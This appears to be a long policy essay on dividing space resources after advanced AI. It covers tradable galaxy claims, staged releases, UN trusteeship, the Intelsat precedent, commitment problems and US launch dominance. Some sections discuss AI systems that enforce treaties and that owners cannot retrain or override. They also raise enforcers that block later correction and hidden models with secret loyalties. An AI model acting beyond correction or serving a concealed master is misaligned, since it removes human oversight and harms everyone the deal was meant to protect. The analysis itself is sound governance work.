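- Everyone receives a claim to space resources and may sell it, possibly after a waiting period that the planners themselves consider somewhat paternalistic.
- As an alternative to allocating everything at once, governments could release 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.
- One plan sets aside 10% for people who have behaved altruistically.
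- Settlers everywhere must obey rules against slavery and torture, and markets and votes help decide what else is harmful enough to stop.

The planners want a broad distribution partly because, if people expect bargaining power to determine the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion improving their positions when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

Dividing the roughly 10 billion reachable galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person more than one. The staged option keeps most of them for later generations and lets people correct mistakes from one round in the next, but the first tenth alone is about a billion galaxies. The later rounds could also come too late. If each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the last tenth would be allocated in 10 billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe would have put most of today's reachable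 galaxies out of reach. A trustee could send probes to occupy them early and hold them for their eventual owners, but it would then control nearly everything.

These terms are a sketch. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post announcing the scenario, one of its authors writes that people should in practice mostly hand such questions to AIs, and that the team wanted to show concretely what the solutions might look like.

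### Whether tradable claims would freeze old fortunes

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes most of the scenario but objects to letting people sell their claims. The rich could buy galaxies with assets they already own on Earth. The distribution of wealth when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived would then carry over to the universe and stay there. The planners accept that this might create a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards.

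The LessWrong critic compares the scheme to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control of much of the economy within a decade.

The critic measures the loss in years of life. Extra mansions soon stop mattering, but a mind that runs on energy could live roughly a thousand times as long on a thousand galaxies as on one. The physics seems right, but the critic goes too far in comparing this loss to the deaths of people in rich countries who cannot afford treatment. A star like the Sun emits about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, which could run one mind for 2 × 10³⁵ years at 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Someone with a single galaxy would have less than the rich but would lack almost nothing.

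The argument about incentives is stronger. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets now and to oppose any safety measure that delays a payout. The planners gave nearly the same warning about bargaining power. Letting people trade claims freely partly brings the problem back.

One commenter on the announcement doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That depends on how poor the sellers are. Private wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion, and the richest 1% own about 45% of it. If they spent a tenth of their holdings on claims, they could offer every person about $2,800, which is more than two years' income for someone living on $3 a day. Many people would accept that much for their claim to a galaxy they never expected to see.

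By 2040 in the scenario, they would have less need to. Alexander describes a citizen's dividend reaching $1.6 million per person per year in 2035. A waiting period that lasted until such payments had begun would therefore do much more good than a fixed five-year one.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would prefer to ban transfers altogether, including loans secured on a share and thousand-year leases. There are legal precedents for such a ban, since most countries forbid the sale of organs and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic expects owners to find some use for their shares anyway, even if they only mine them and send the output home.

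A ban on trading shares would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, since someone might reasonably prefer a nearby star now to a galaxy that nobody will reach for a billion years. The ban would also be hard to enforce. An owner who promises a buyer all of a star's output for the next million years has effectively sold the star, so somebody would have to check private contracts for as long as the shares existed. A better compromise might be to let people swap shares of similar value but not sell them for assets on Earth.

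Another commenter thinks more radical redistribution could become acceptable if AI did all the work. People often defend inequality as a reward for talent and hard work, and many accept it because they hope to become rich themselves, but neither reason would then apply.

### Allocating space in shells

The critic also proposes allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now. A future competition or civic process would assign each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick. In uniform space, the volume of the nth shell is proportional to n³ − (n − 1)³, which gives 1, 7 and 19 for the first three. The first allocation is therefore 1/27 of the combined volume of these three shells, or just under 4%.

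Our galaxy is not uniform. Most of its stars lie in a disc, so beyond the nearest region a shell grows roughly with area and not with volume. If the disc is a slab 1,000 light years thick with the Sun in the middle, the shares are:

| Distance in light years | Uniform space | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 26% | 34% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 70% | 56% |

The first allocation is nearly three times as large a share in the disc, but it is still tiny compared with the galaxy. At the local stellar density, it contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. This proposal is therefore far more cautious than releasing 10% of everything, although both are staged.

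Distance is a crude way to divide resources, however. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light years away, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. More than 2,000 successive shells between them would contain very few stars. Governments could avoid this by releasing a set number of stars in each round.

Fast probes would also leave less time to decide than the proposal suggests. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light reaches a star 10,000 light years away after about 10,100 years. A message from Earth takes 10,000 years, so people would have about a century after launch to decide who owned that star. With a probe at half the speed of light, they would have 10,000 years. The trust would have to limit the speed of probes or make them wait at the boundary of the allocated region for permission to continue.

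### Copies, children and equal shares

Equal shares also require a way to count people. If later rounds gave one share to each person alive, people could gain shares by copying themselves. Someone whose copies doubled every year would have about 8.6 billion after 33 years, more than the number of people alive today, and together the copies would be entitled to about half of the next round.

The critic suggests treating all copies of a person as one person. This works for copies made the week before a count, but it would be unfair to copies that had lived separate lives for a century. People could also have many children and train them to share their parents' aims. The critic would consider such training, if forced, a violation of the children's rights, but governments might struggle to distinguish it from a strict upbringing.

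The trust could instead issue one share to each person alive on a fixed date and make that person's copies and descendants divide it. People would then gain no extra shares by copying themselves. But a child's share would depend on the size of its family, and new AI minds with no human ancestor would get nothing unless the trust set some shares aside for them.

### Shares for autocracies and fanatics

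A further objection is that a guaranteed share could make a dictatorship permanent. If governments received space in proportion to population, China would get about 17%, or 1.7 billion galaxies. Its rulers could then decide how enormous numbers of people lived, and the agreement would protect those rulers from outside interference. Giving shares to individuals would be safer in theory, but a government that controlled its citizens could control their shares too.

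Excluding autocracies would probably mean having no agreement, since China is one of the two states whose consent matters most. The trust could instead guarantee everyone a right to leave, as one participant in the forum discussion suggests, but this would be of little use to someone whose nearest alternative was a thousand light years away. Later releases could also depend on how governments had treated people under earlier ones. That would give a dictator some reason to behave better, but the trustee would have to judge powerful governments, which the United Nations has always found difficult.

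Commenters have a similar worry about religious and political fanatics. A defender of the scheme replies that agreeing to live and let live ended many religious wars, and also expects dogmas to change within a few thousand years. Others point out that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that this could spread as people competed to show their loyalty. Beliefs that lasted for centuries without such help might then last indefinitely. This strengthens the case for a small first release, because people could check whether beliefs were becoming fixed in this way before they allocated more.

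### Whether anyone would honour the claims

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the assumption that people will be able to exchange AI shares for moons and galaxies. It attributes this expectation to a failure to imagine how completely superintelligence could change the world. Property depends on someone enforcing it, and an AI system or small group that had taken control would have no obvious reason to respect a certificate for a distant galaxy.

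The Treaty of Tordesillas gives some reason to doubt that an early division of space would last. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide lands outside Europe that neither had yet reached. They kept to the line reasonably well for some time, but England, France and the Netherlands never accepted it and founded colonies on land it had assigned to Spain or Portugal. Later generations might also cancel a division they considered absurd, particularly if they learned that their ancestors had sold whole galaxies for a few thousand dollars.

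This is a good reason not to rely on the certificates, but a weak reason to have no plan. If property rights disappear, we will have wasted some effort planning how to distribute them, but if they survive and nobody has a plan, the galaxies will go to whoever gets there first.

### Who could be the trustee

The United Nations already has a Trusteeship Council, but it is inactive. It supervised 11 territories after the Second World War and suspended its work in 1994, after the last of them, Palau, became independent. In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of politicians and experts, proposed putting the council in charge of the global commons. Two years later Secretary-General Kofi Annan suggested a similar role covering the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. António Guterres revived the idea in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, suggesting that the council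 represent future generations. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance*, a forum post, describes the summit that the report called for as an opportunity to develop space rules. Governments held the summit in 2024 but did not change the council.

The old system had features worth copying. Each territory was supposed to move towards self-government or independence, which gave the system a purpose and an end point. The council reviewed annual reports, accepted petitions from inhabitants and sent missions to visit them. But this supervision did little to restrain a powerful state that wanted the territory for its own purposes. The United States tested more than 60 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was their trustee.

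Giving the council responsibility for space would probably require a UN Charter amendment, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify. The United States seems unlikely to do so. *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 President Trump issued a declaration of American aspirations to settle the solar system and beyond.

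The United States and China could act as joint trustees and would have the power to enforce their decisions, but they would also have the most to gain from abusing the position. In AI 2040's regulatory deal, other countries get benefits and a seat but little real say in decisions. A similar arrangement would suit the trust poorly, because people in those countries are supposed to own most of it.

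A superintelligent AI could be the trustee instead, if people could verify its aims. In the scenario Alexander describes, aligned AIs take final control of nuclear weapons while elected and party leaders continue to make policy. Similarly, a space trust could have the AI block unauthorised claims while a human body with no forces of its own decides when to release more resources. Neither could take the resources alone, unless the AI's designers had secretly kept control of it.

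### Intelsat's temporary terms

In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill cites Intelsat as a precedent for expiry dates. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States was far ahead of Western Europe in communications satellites. European governments wanted to join a global system, but a permanent agreement would have locked in American control before their own companies had any experience.

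The interim agreements, which opened for signature in August 1964, gave the American company Comsat 61% of the votes and made it manager of the system. New members would dilute its share, though never below half. For important decisions, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. In return, everyone agreed to negotiate permanent terms, aiming to have them in force by January 1970.

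More than 60 countries had joined by the time those negotiations opened in 1969. The definitive agreements, which entered into force in February 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system, capped any member's vote at 40% and phased out Comsat's management over six years. The United States had its satellites working early, and the other members were able to renegotiate the terms as promised.

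The three-year delay did little harm because the interim agreements stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. Members therefore never faced the kind of gap Australia risked over Antarctic mining. But under this design, a party that likes the interim terms can prolong the talks.

The United States also had practical reasons to give up some control. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station and a network at the other end, and foreign governments owned most of those. The US technical lead was also shrinking. A state that mined asteroids with its own robots would not need foreign partners in this way, and if its industry doubled every year, that industry would be 512 times as large after a nine-year interim period. The terms of a space trust modelled on Intelsat would therefore have to be renegotiated much sooner, and its first release of resources would have to be too small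 to give anyone a permanent advantage.

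## Whether a state or company with a decisive AI lead could be bound

A state whose industry doubled every year might refuse to renegotiate anything. Governments generally keep a treaty when breaking it would hurt them more than keeping it, through retaliation, lost trade or lost trust. A decisive AI lead is one large enough for its holder to override everyone else's resistance, so it could remove all of those deterrents. The holder might be a government, or a company that its own government could no longer control.

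### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states go to war when both would do better to divide what they are fighting over peacefully. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so.

In a simple example, the United States and China want the same 100 units of space resources, and each would lose 10 units by going to war. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything, so each could expect 40 units on average, and both would prefer an equal split. But by next year the United States will be certain to win a war, and it could then take all 100 units, whatever it had promised. China therefore attacks now, because it expects 40 units from fighting and nothing from waiting, although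 both countries would have been better off with an equal split that lasted.

Nuclear weapons change this calculation, since nobody gains by starting a war in which each side loses more than 50 units. Sabotage of data centres or launch sites might still seem worth the risk. A country that expects to win therefore has its own reason to want a binding deal, because a rival that trusts its promises has less need to strike first.

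*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a bargain in which a power accepts a guaranteed 20% share instead of a 20% chance of everything. The bargain appeals to both powers only until they know who will win.

How sure a party must be before it breaks the deal depends on what the deal gives it. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the winner of a race would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each side's utility is the logarithm of what it controls. If a party to the deal tries to seize everything, succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends up with 1 unit, it gains on average when:

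p × log₁₀(10,000) > log₁₀(units it has under the deal)

With half the resources, this becomes 4p > 3.70, so the party needs to be more than 92% sure of success.

| Party's share under the deal | Chance of success above which breaking it pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

A deal can therefore hold despite a large lead as long as the leader has some doubt about winning, but a decisive lead removes that doubt.

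### Leads on Earth, around the Sun and between stars

Jordan Stone describes three stages of competition in which one actor could take control of the long-term future. The first is for Earth's resources, through superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins that, the second is for the Sun's energy, through a Dyson swarm. The third is for the galaxy. He guesses that the first stage accounts for about 70% of how the future turns out, the second for about 30%, and the third for almost nothing. An actor with even a partial swarm could launch faster probes than anyone else and stop rivals from launching theirs, so control of the galaxy would probably be decided within the solar system.

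The danger in the second stage is that catching up soon becomes very expensive. Stone estimates that a first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five, which means the area would double roughly every eight months. If the first mover started with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would need to spend $40 billion to match its collector area.

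Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, replied that growth on Earth might settle the contest before the second stage. His argument depends on economies growing faster as they get bigger. If one economy starts 1.5 times the size of another, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, initially 6% and 4% a year, the larger will be 2.25 times the size of the smaller after 10 years, 6 times after 15 and 13.5 times after 16. If both grew at the same steady rate, the ratio would stay at 1.5. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy soon after year 16, so growth must slow at some point, but by then the smaller economy may have no way to resist.

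Davidson's argument assumes that the larger economy does not trade with the smaller one, since trade would spread some of the gains. Stone answers that a country falling behind on Earth could change strategy and put all its resources into space. That is possible, but a crash programme bigger than Apollo would be hard to hide, and the leader on Earth would have strong reason to copy or stop it. Davidson says he might be wrong. If he is right, an agreement would have to cover AI and industry on Earth as well as space.

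### American control of launch

SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, according to its share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). It launched over 2,200 tons in 2025. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses an estimate that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once Starship is flying.

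A rough calculation suggests that figure is plausible. Launchers other than SpaceX put up at most about 550 tons in 2025. If that total stayed the same, SpaceX would need to launch about 54,000 tons a year to reach 99% of all mass launched, or roughly one Starship flight a day carrying 150 tons. If the others increased their launches tenfold, SpaceX would need ten flights a day. The estimate therefore depends on Starship working as planned and on China not soon building something similar.

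A country with that much capacity could try to keep others out of space. One way is to fill the best orbits with data centres or claim the best lunar sites, which Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) call a soft lock-out in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* They estimate that this would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a rival's build of about $1 trillion, an increase that a determined government could afford. An earlier Forethought study found that deliberately filling orbit with debris would not keep others out either.

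In a hard lock-out, armed satellites would fire interceptors at rival rockets as they rose from their launch pads. Stone and his co-authors estimate that this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. These figures cover today's fixed launch sites, so a rival could raise the cost by launching from ships or from many new sites. The United States already plans a similar system, Golden Dome, to shoot down missiles, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

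Whether such interceptors would work is disputed. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that they would not. But a system that let through too many missiles to protect cities could still ruin a space programme. If it stopped 70 of every 100 nuclear missiles, the other 30 would be a catastrophe for the defender. At the same loss rate, a country trying to build industry in orbit would have to pay for more than three rockets for every cargo that arrived.

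The podcast discusses several ways rivals could fight back, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Russia and China are already working together to build weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites, according to documents published in July by three European news outlets and described in The Space Review. One Chinese presentation called the constellation a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, report that the US Air Force secretary announced on 14 September that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit, but would not say what kind or how many. They argue that the outcome of a space war would depend on who could keep launching through a long fight, which favours the country with the most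 rockets.

Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out but to hold back from using it. There are good reasons to expect this restraint, since shooting down a Chinese cargo rocket would be an attack on a nuclear power, and Stone and colleagues include the threat of war on Earth among the ways to break a lock-out. But the restraint depends on nuclear deterrence, and the podcast also discusses whether dominance in space could break that deterrence. There is also nothing to bind a later president to the same choice.

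Overall, Stone and his co-authors give a 5% chance that lock-out leads to a decisive lead. They give 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could recover from, and 10% to space merely reflecting the balance of power on Earth. They trace the idea that controlling orbit brings power on the ground to Everett Dolman's book *Astropolitik* (2002), but they know of no earlier attempt to price a lock-out like this one.

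### Signing before anyone is ahead

The simplest way to bind a leader is for the rival governments to sign an agreement before either has a decisive lead. This would only work if both believed that one of them could win everything and neither was almost certain of winning. They would not have to agree on the odds, because on Forethought's numbers each could think it had a 90% chance of winning and still prefer a guaranteed half.

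China may not accept the first premise. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, humanoid robots and much else. A confident, rising country might not sign an invasive agreement to prevent a defeat it does not expect. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. China's advantages might even make a deal easier, since each country would have something the other lacked.

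A signature alone would do nothing about the commitment problem. Forethought suggests a long series of small steps, much like MacAskill's matching pledges on power stations. Each side would retaliate if the other grew too fast or grabbed too much. This works if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

Fast growth makes the second condition hard to meet. If both countries agree to double their industry each year and one secretly quadruples its own, it will be 19% larger after three months, twice as large after a year and eight times as large after three years. Annual inspections would therefore be too infrequent. Factories and power stations are large and hot, so satellites and on-site inspectors could check them, as they checked missiles under American-Soviet arms treaties. But an improvement in AI software could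 give a comparable advantage without any new construction for satellites to detect.

Each country could also agree to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower could attack without suffering retaliation. For space, a similar treaty might forbid interceptors in orbit, or require each side to keep its collectors where the other could disable them. A country would then need a much bigger advantage to break the treaty safely, but most generals would be reluctant to defend these terms to a legislature.

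A more modest deal might cover only the resources that anyone could use within about 20 years and commit the parties to renegotiate near the end of that period. Forethought points out that whoever is stronger then will get better terms. Both sides know this from the start, so they may race to be ahead by the renewal date, and the first deal may collapse before it expires.

### AI systems that enforce the agreement

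Advanced AI might let governments make promises they could not later break. In one version, each side gives an AI system control of some of its forces, and the system retaliates against any breach, even when that side's leaders would rather not. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear reply if the leadership could no longer give the order. An AI system could respond more proportionately, with a small penalty for a small breach. In another version, a government gives the system power over its own side. If the government seized its partner's asteroid, for instance, the AI would shut down the government's own data centres.

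This works only if the AI is disposed to enforce the deal and its owner cannot retrain it, replace it or work around it. The partner must also be able to confirm both conditions. An inspector could establish that the approved system was running by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files with an agreed one. Predicting what that system would do in a crisis is much harder, and nobody can yet do it with the confidence such a deal would need. Even a perfect inspection of that system would not rule out a second one elsewhere, with no restraints and a secret loyalty to the president.

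Mistakes are also more dangerous when nobody can overrule the system. If it mistook a research station for a factory, it might start a war that both governments wanted to avoid. Smaller penalties and a delay before each one would help, but a leader could use the delay to disable the system. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" about binding deals between great powers, though it acknowledges that the most promising methods may seem too strange or untested to the people in charge.

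### Promises that never expire

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that advanced AI could make commitments bind indefinitely. Human institutions drift because officials retire, their successors want different things and judges reinterpret old texts. An AI enforcer could keep exact copies of its instructions in many places and compare them to repair any errors. It could interpret a treaty the same way a thousand years later, even if its makers had died or lost interest.

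An enforcer strong enough to stop the leading state or company from breaking a treaty could also stop everyone from correcting a mistake in it. If a treaty signed in 2035 divided space among the citizens of existing countries and left out digital minds, people might all agree by 2060 that this was unjust, and the enforcer could still block any change. Its designers could let it accept reforms, but then they would have to define the difference between a reform and a betrayal, and the leader would call any change it wanted a reform.

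MacAskill's remedy is an expiry date. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Expiry protects people from a bad rule, but for space it has a drawback, because a future leader would know exactly when it may stop sharing.

It would be better for the AI to permanently enforce only a narrow guarantee that neither party will attack the other or take its share, and for all the rules about using space to lapse unless the parties renew them. A mistake in the guarantee would still be permanent, but a narrow guarantee leaves less room for mistakes. Governments could also limit the guarantee to a small part of the solar system at first, and extend it only after the AI had enforced it successfully for some years.

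### AI 2040's deal and what it leaves out

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the most detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years.

The plan starts with computer chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the companies and factories that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. The two governments would tell these chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and each would help to audit the sales. The governments would find existing chips through the power use of large data centres and manufacturers' customer records. The planners think this would locate 98.5% of those chips.

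The missing chips, about 1.5% of the world's computing power, could matter. If running costs kept falling about tenfold a year, as in early 2025, a hidden project with all of those chips would need less than two years to be able to do as much AI work as the whole world could at the start. It would probably make slower progress on its own with so few chips, but the inspectors would have to keep looking.

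The plan then enables each country to destroy the other's AI computing, but only by losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half of an agreement, because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In general, a practice is banned if a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The paper argues that such a deal merely gives both powers better information before they use force. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

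A second objection is that the trigger would be harder to verify than in nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. Whether an AI project had become dangerous would be judged by a panel of experts who disagree. Governments might therefore hesitate in a real emergency, or use the threat for another purpose. For example, China could destroy everyone's chips if it decided that its economy depended on them less than America's did.

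In a reply to the critic, an AI Futures Project author wrote that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. That seems right, but it does not answer the worry that governments would refuse to sign without knowing how disputes would end. A council or court would settle most disputes more easily than threats, but it could not bind a country that no longer faced the threat of destruction.

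The stalemate lasts only while each country can strike the other's chips, and moving chips far from Earth could end it. Data centres in low orbit are easy to see and fairly easy to hit, but SpaceX's later plans involve lunar factories that send AI satellites into deep space. A country with enough computing there could destroy its rival's chips on Earth and keep most of its own. A deal on AI would therefore need to limit computing far from Earth, and governments would have to adopt that limit before the first lunar factory opened.

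### An enforcer with several owners

The parties could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that the United States and China had designed jointly, with enough force to deter either from breaking the deal. A human world police would be an obvious target for takeover, since whoever controlled it would have power over every country. AI systems might be harder to bribe or threaten, and engineers from both countries could check every part of the design.

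The enforcer would need to be stronger than the leader, so the leader would have to contribute forces while it could still refuse. The enforcer would also have to stay stronger. If its budget were fixed while national industry doubled every year, it would be too weak within a few years. It could automatically receive a share of each country's output, but then it might eventually become too strong for either country to resist.

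Sharing can start well before there is an army. Forethought mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly. It also cites the European Union, whose members merged their trade policies, competition rules and, in some cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. MacAskill notes that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all hold important parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and that new chip factories take years to build. These countries could refuse to supply a leader that broke its word, but their leverage would last only until the leader could make the equipment itself.

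The owners might also conspire. One commenter on the critique argues that any plan to share power has a close variant in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that variant. The author from the project answers that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator. This is a fair reply, but countries outside the arrangement would still have little protection, because two powers that can stop each other from taking an asteroid could also agree to split it equally. Outsiders would need their own inspectors, and preferably an essential role in the process.

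### Binding the leader at home

Unlike international law, domestic law has police to enforce it. If the leader is a company, its government can freeze its accounts, cancel its licences and arrest its directors. MacAskill thinks restrictions on space claims could come from decisions by the leading countries, especially the United States. A country could put such a restriction in its national space law without other countries' agreement.

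The government has to remain stronger than the company and less dependent on it. A state that gets most of its launches and some of its military AI from one supplier may be unable to risk enforcing its own rules against that supplier. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, recommends that the United States write conditions into space contracts while public demand still gives the government leverage. It also wants the government to keep alternative launch companies in business and put public representatives on the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure.

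A law is less useful against the government that made it. The legislature can repeal it, and the executive can reinterpret it, as the US executive branch did when it used a domestic statute to license seabed mining outside the international system. Soldiers and officials may refuse an illegal order, but if AI systems replaced most of them, a president could ignore the courts with much less resistance. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, using several military suppliers, and having more than one branch of government provide oversight.

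Foreign governments can partly verify domestic legal restraint because they can read statutes and follow court cases, but they would learn less about a classified programme. They would also reasonably worry that the law would hold only until breaking it would bring a decisive lead.

### Responding to a visible launch

Rivals might not need to trust the leader if they could stop it early. Industry in space depends on launches from Earth until it can supply itself, and anyone with the right sensors can see a launch. A large launch campaign is therefore a fairly clear warning compared with progress in AI software.

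Rivals would have little time to act. On Stone's figures, the industry they faced would be about three times its starting size after one year and 80 times after four. They would have to recognise the project, agree on a response and carry it out before factories in space stopped needing cargo from Earth. They should probably start with something small, such as a demand for inspection, then move to sanctions on suppliers and then to jamming, because if destroying the site were the only option, they would be likely to wait until it was too late.

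Disguise is the main way the restraint could fail. Stone gives about a 20% chance that someone could pass off the start of a Dyson swarm as an asteroid mine, and thinks the disguise would not last long. Governments could reduce the risk by inspecting cargo before launch, as they would for a ban on probes. But a country that launches 99% of the world's space cargo could refuse inspection, and the others would need ground-based weapons or economic pressure to make it agree.

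A country with weapons that could enforce a moratorium could also use them to enforce its own monopoly. If the United States put interceptors in orbit to stop unauthorised launches, China would have to trust its decisions about which launches were unauthorised. Weapons on the ground are less suited to a blockade, and more than one country could keep them, so they would be a better basis for mutual restraint.

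### Concessions that cost the leader little

A leader that nobody could stop might still choose to share, because it would lose very little by giving away 1% of the solar system's energy. That 1% is more than 20 million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

As with an early bargain, this works less well with a leader who wants as much of the universe as possible. It also depends on the gift not threatening the leader. If the others received 1% of all industry and doubled it each year while the leader's share did not grow, they would catch up in less than seven years. A leader worried about this would prefer to give away energy or income and keep the factories. Recipients could easily check each delivery, but they would have no assurance that deliveries would continue.

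To make the gift last, the leader would have to give away something it could not easily take back, which might include distant stars. Stone guesses that an attacker would need about five times a defender's resources to take a developed star system. If so, a country that had settled even a few stars could hold them against a rival with a moderate advantage. But the leader would first have to let the settlers arrive and build their defences, and it would lose the ability to control them at about the same time as everyone else did.

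### Whether rules made before advanced AI will matter

All of these arrangements might prove irrelevant. A state or company with a decisive lead in superintelligence could discard old treaties, and a cooperative world with superintelligent advisers could write much better ones. On this view, people today know too little about future technology to write useful space law for it.

MacAskill replies that early rules can set defaults. Governments may have only a few years' warning of large-scale settlement, which leaves little time to invent a system, so they will probably adopt whatever rules already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI. For example, a deal that depends on nobody knowing who will win will no longer be possible by the time the winner can ask its AI for advice.

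The history of radio spectrum auctions gives some support to the idea of defaults. According to Forethought, people treated the first serious proposal to auction spectrum in the United States as a joke. When the government eventually held its first auction, it raised more than $600 million, and later auctions raised tens of billions. The idea was available when the government needed it. But that government was still subject to courts and elections, so the example is weak evidence of how a country with a decisive lead would behave.

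Defaults should matter most when a state or company is ahead but still needs partners. If Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse's odds are roughly right, this is the most likely result of an early lead in space, although their odds do not cover a decisive lead won on Earth. A leader in that position could lose trade and alliances by publicly repudiating an existing clause, so it may prefer to follow it.

Old rules could also influence a stronger leader through its AI. If governments require AI systems to obey the law, a system asked to plan a seizure of the asteroid belt will apply whatever law is in force at the time. Current American law would give it little reason to refuse.
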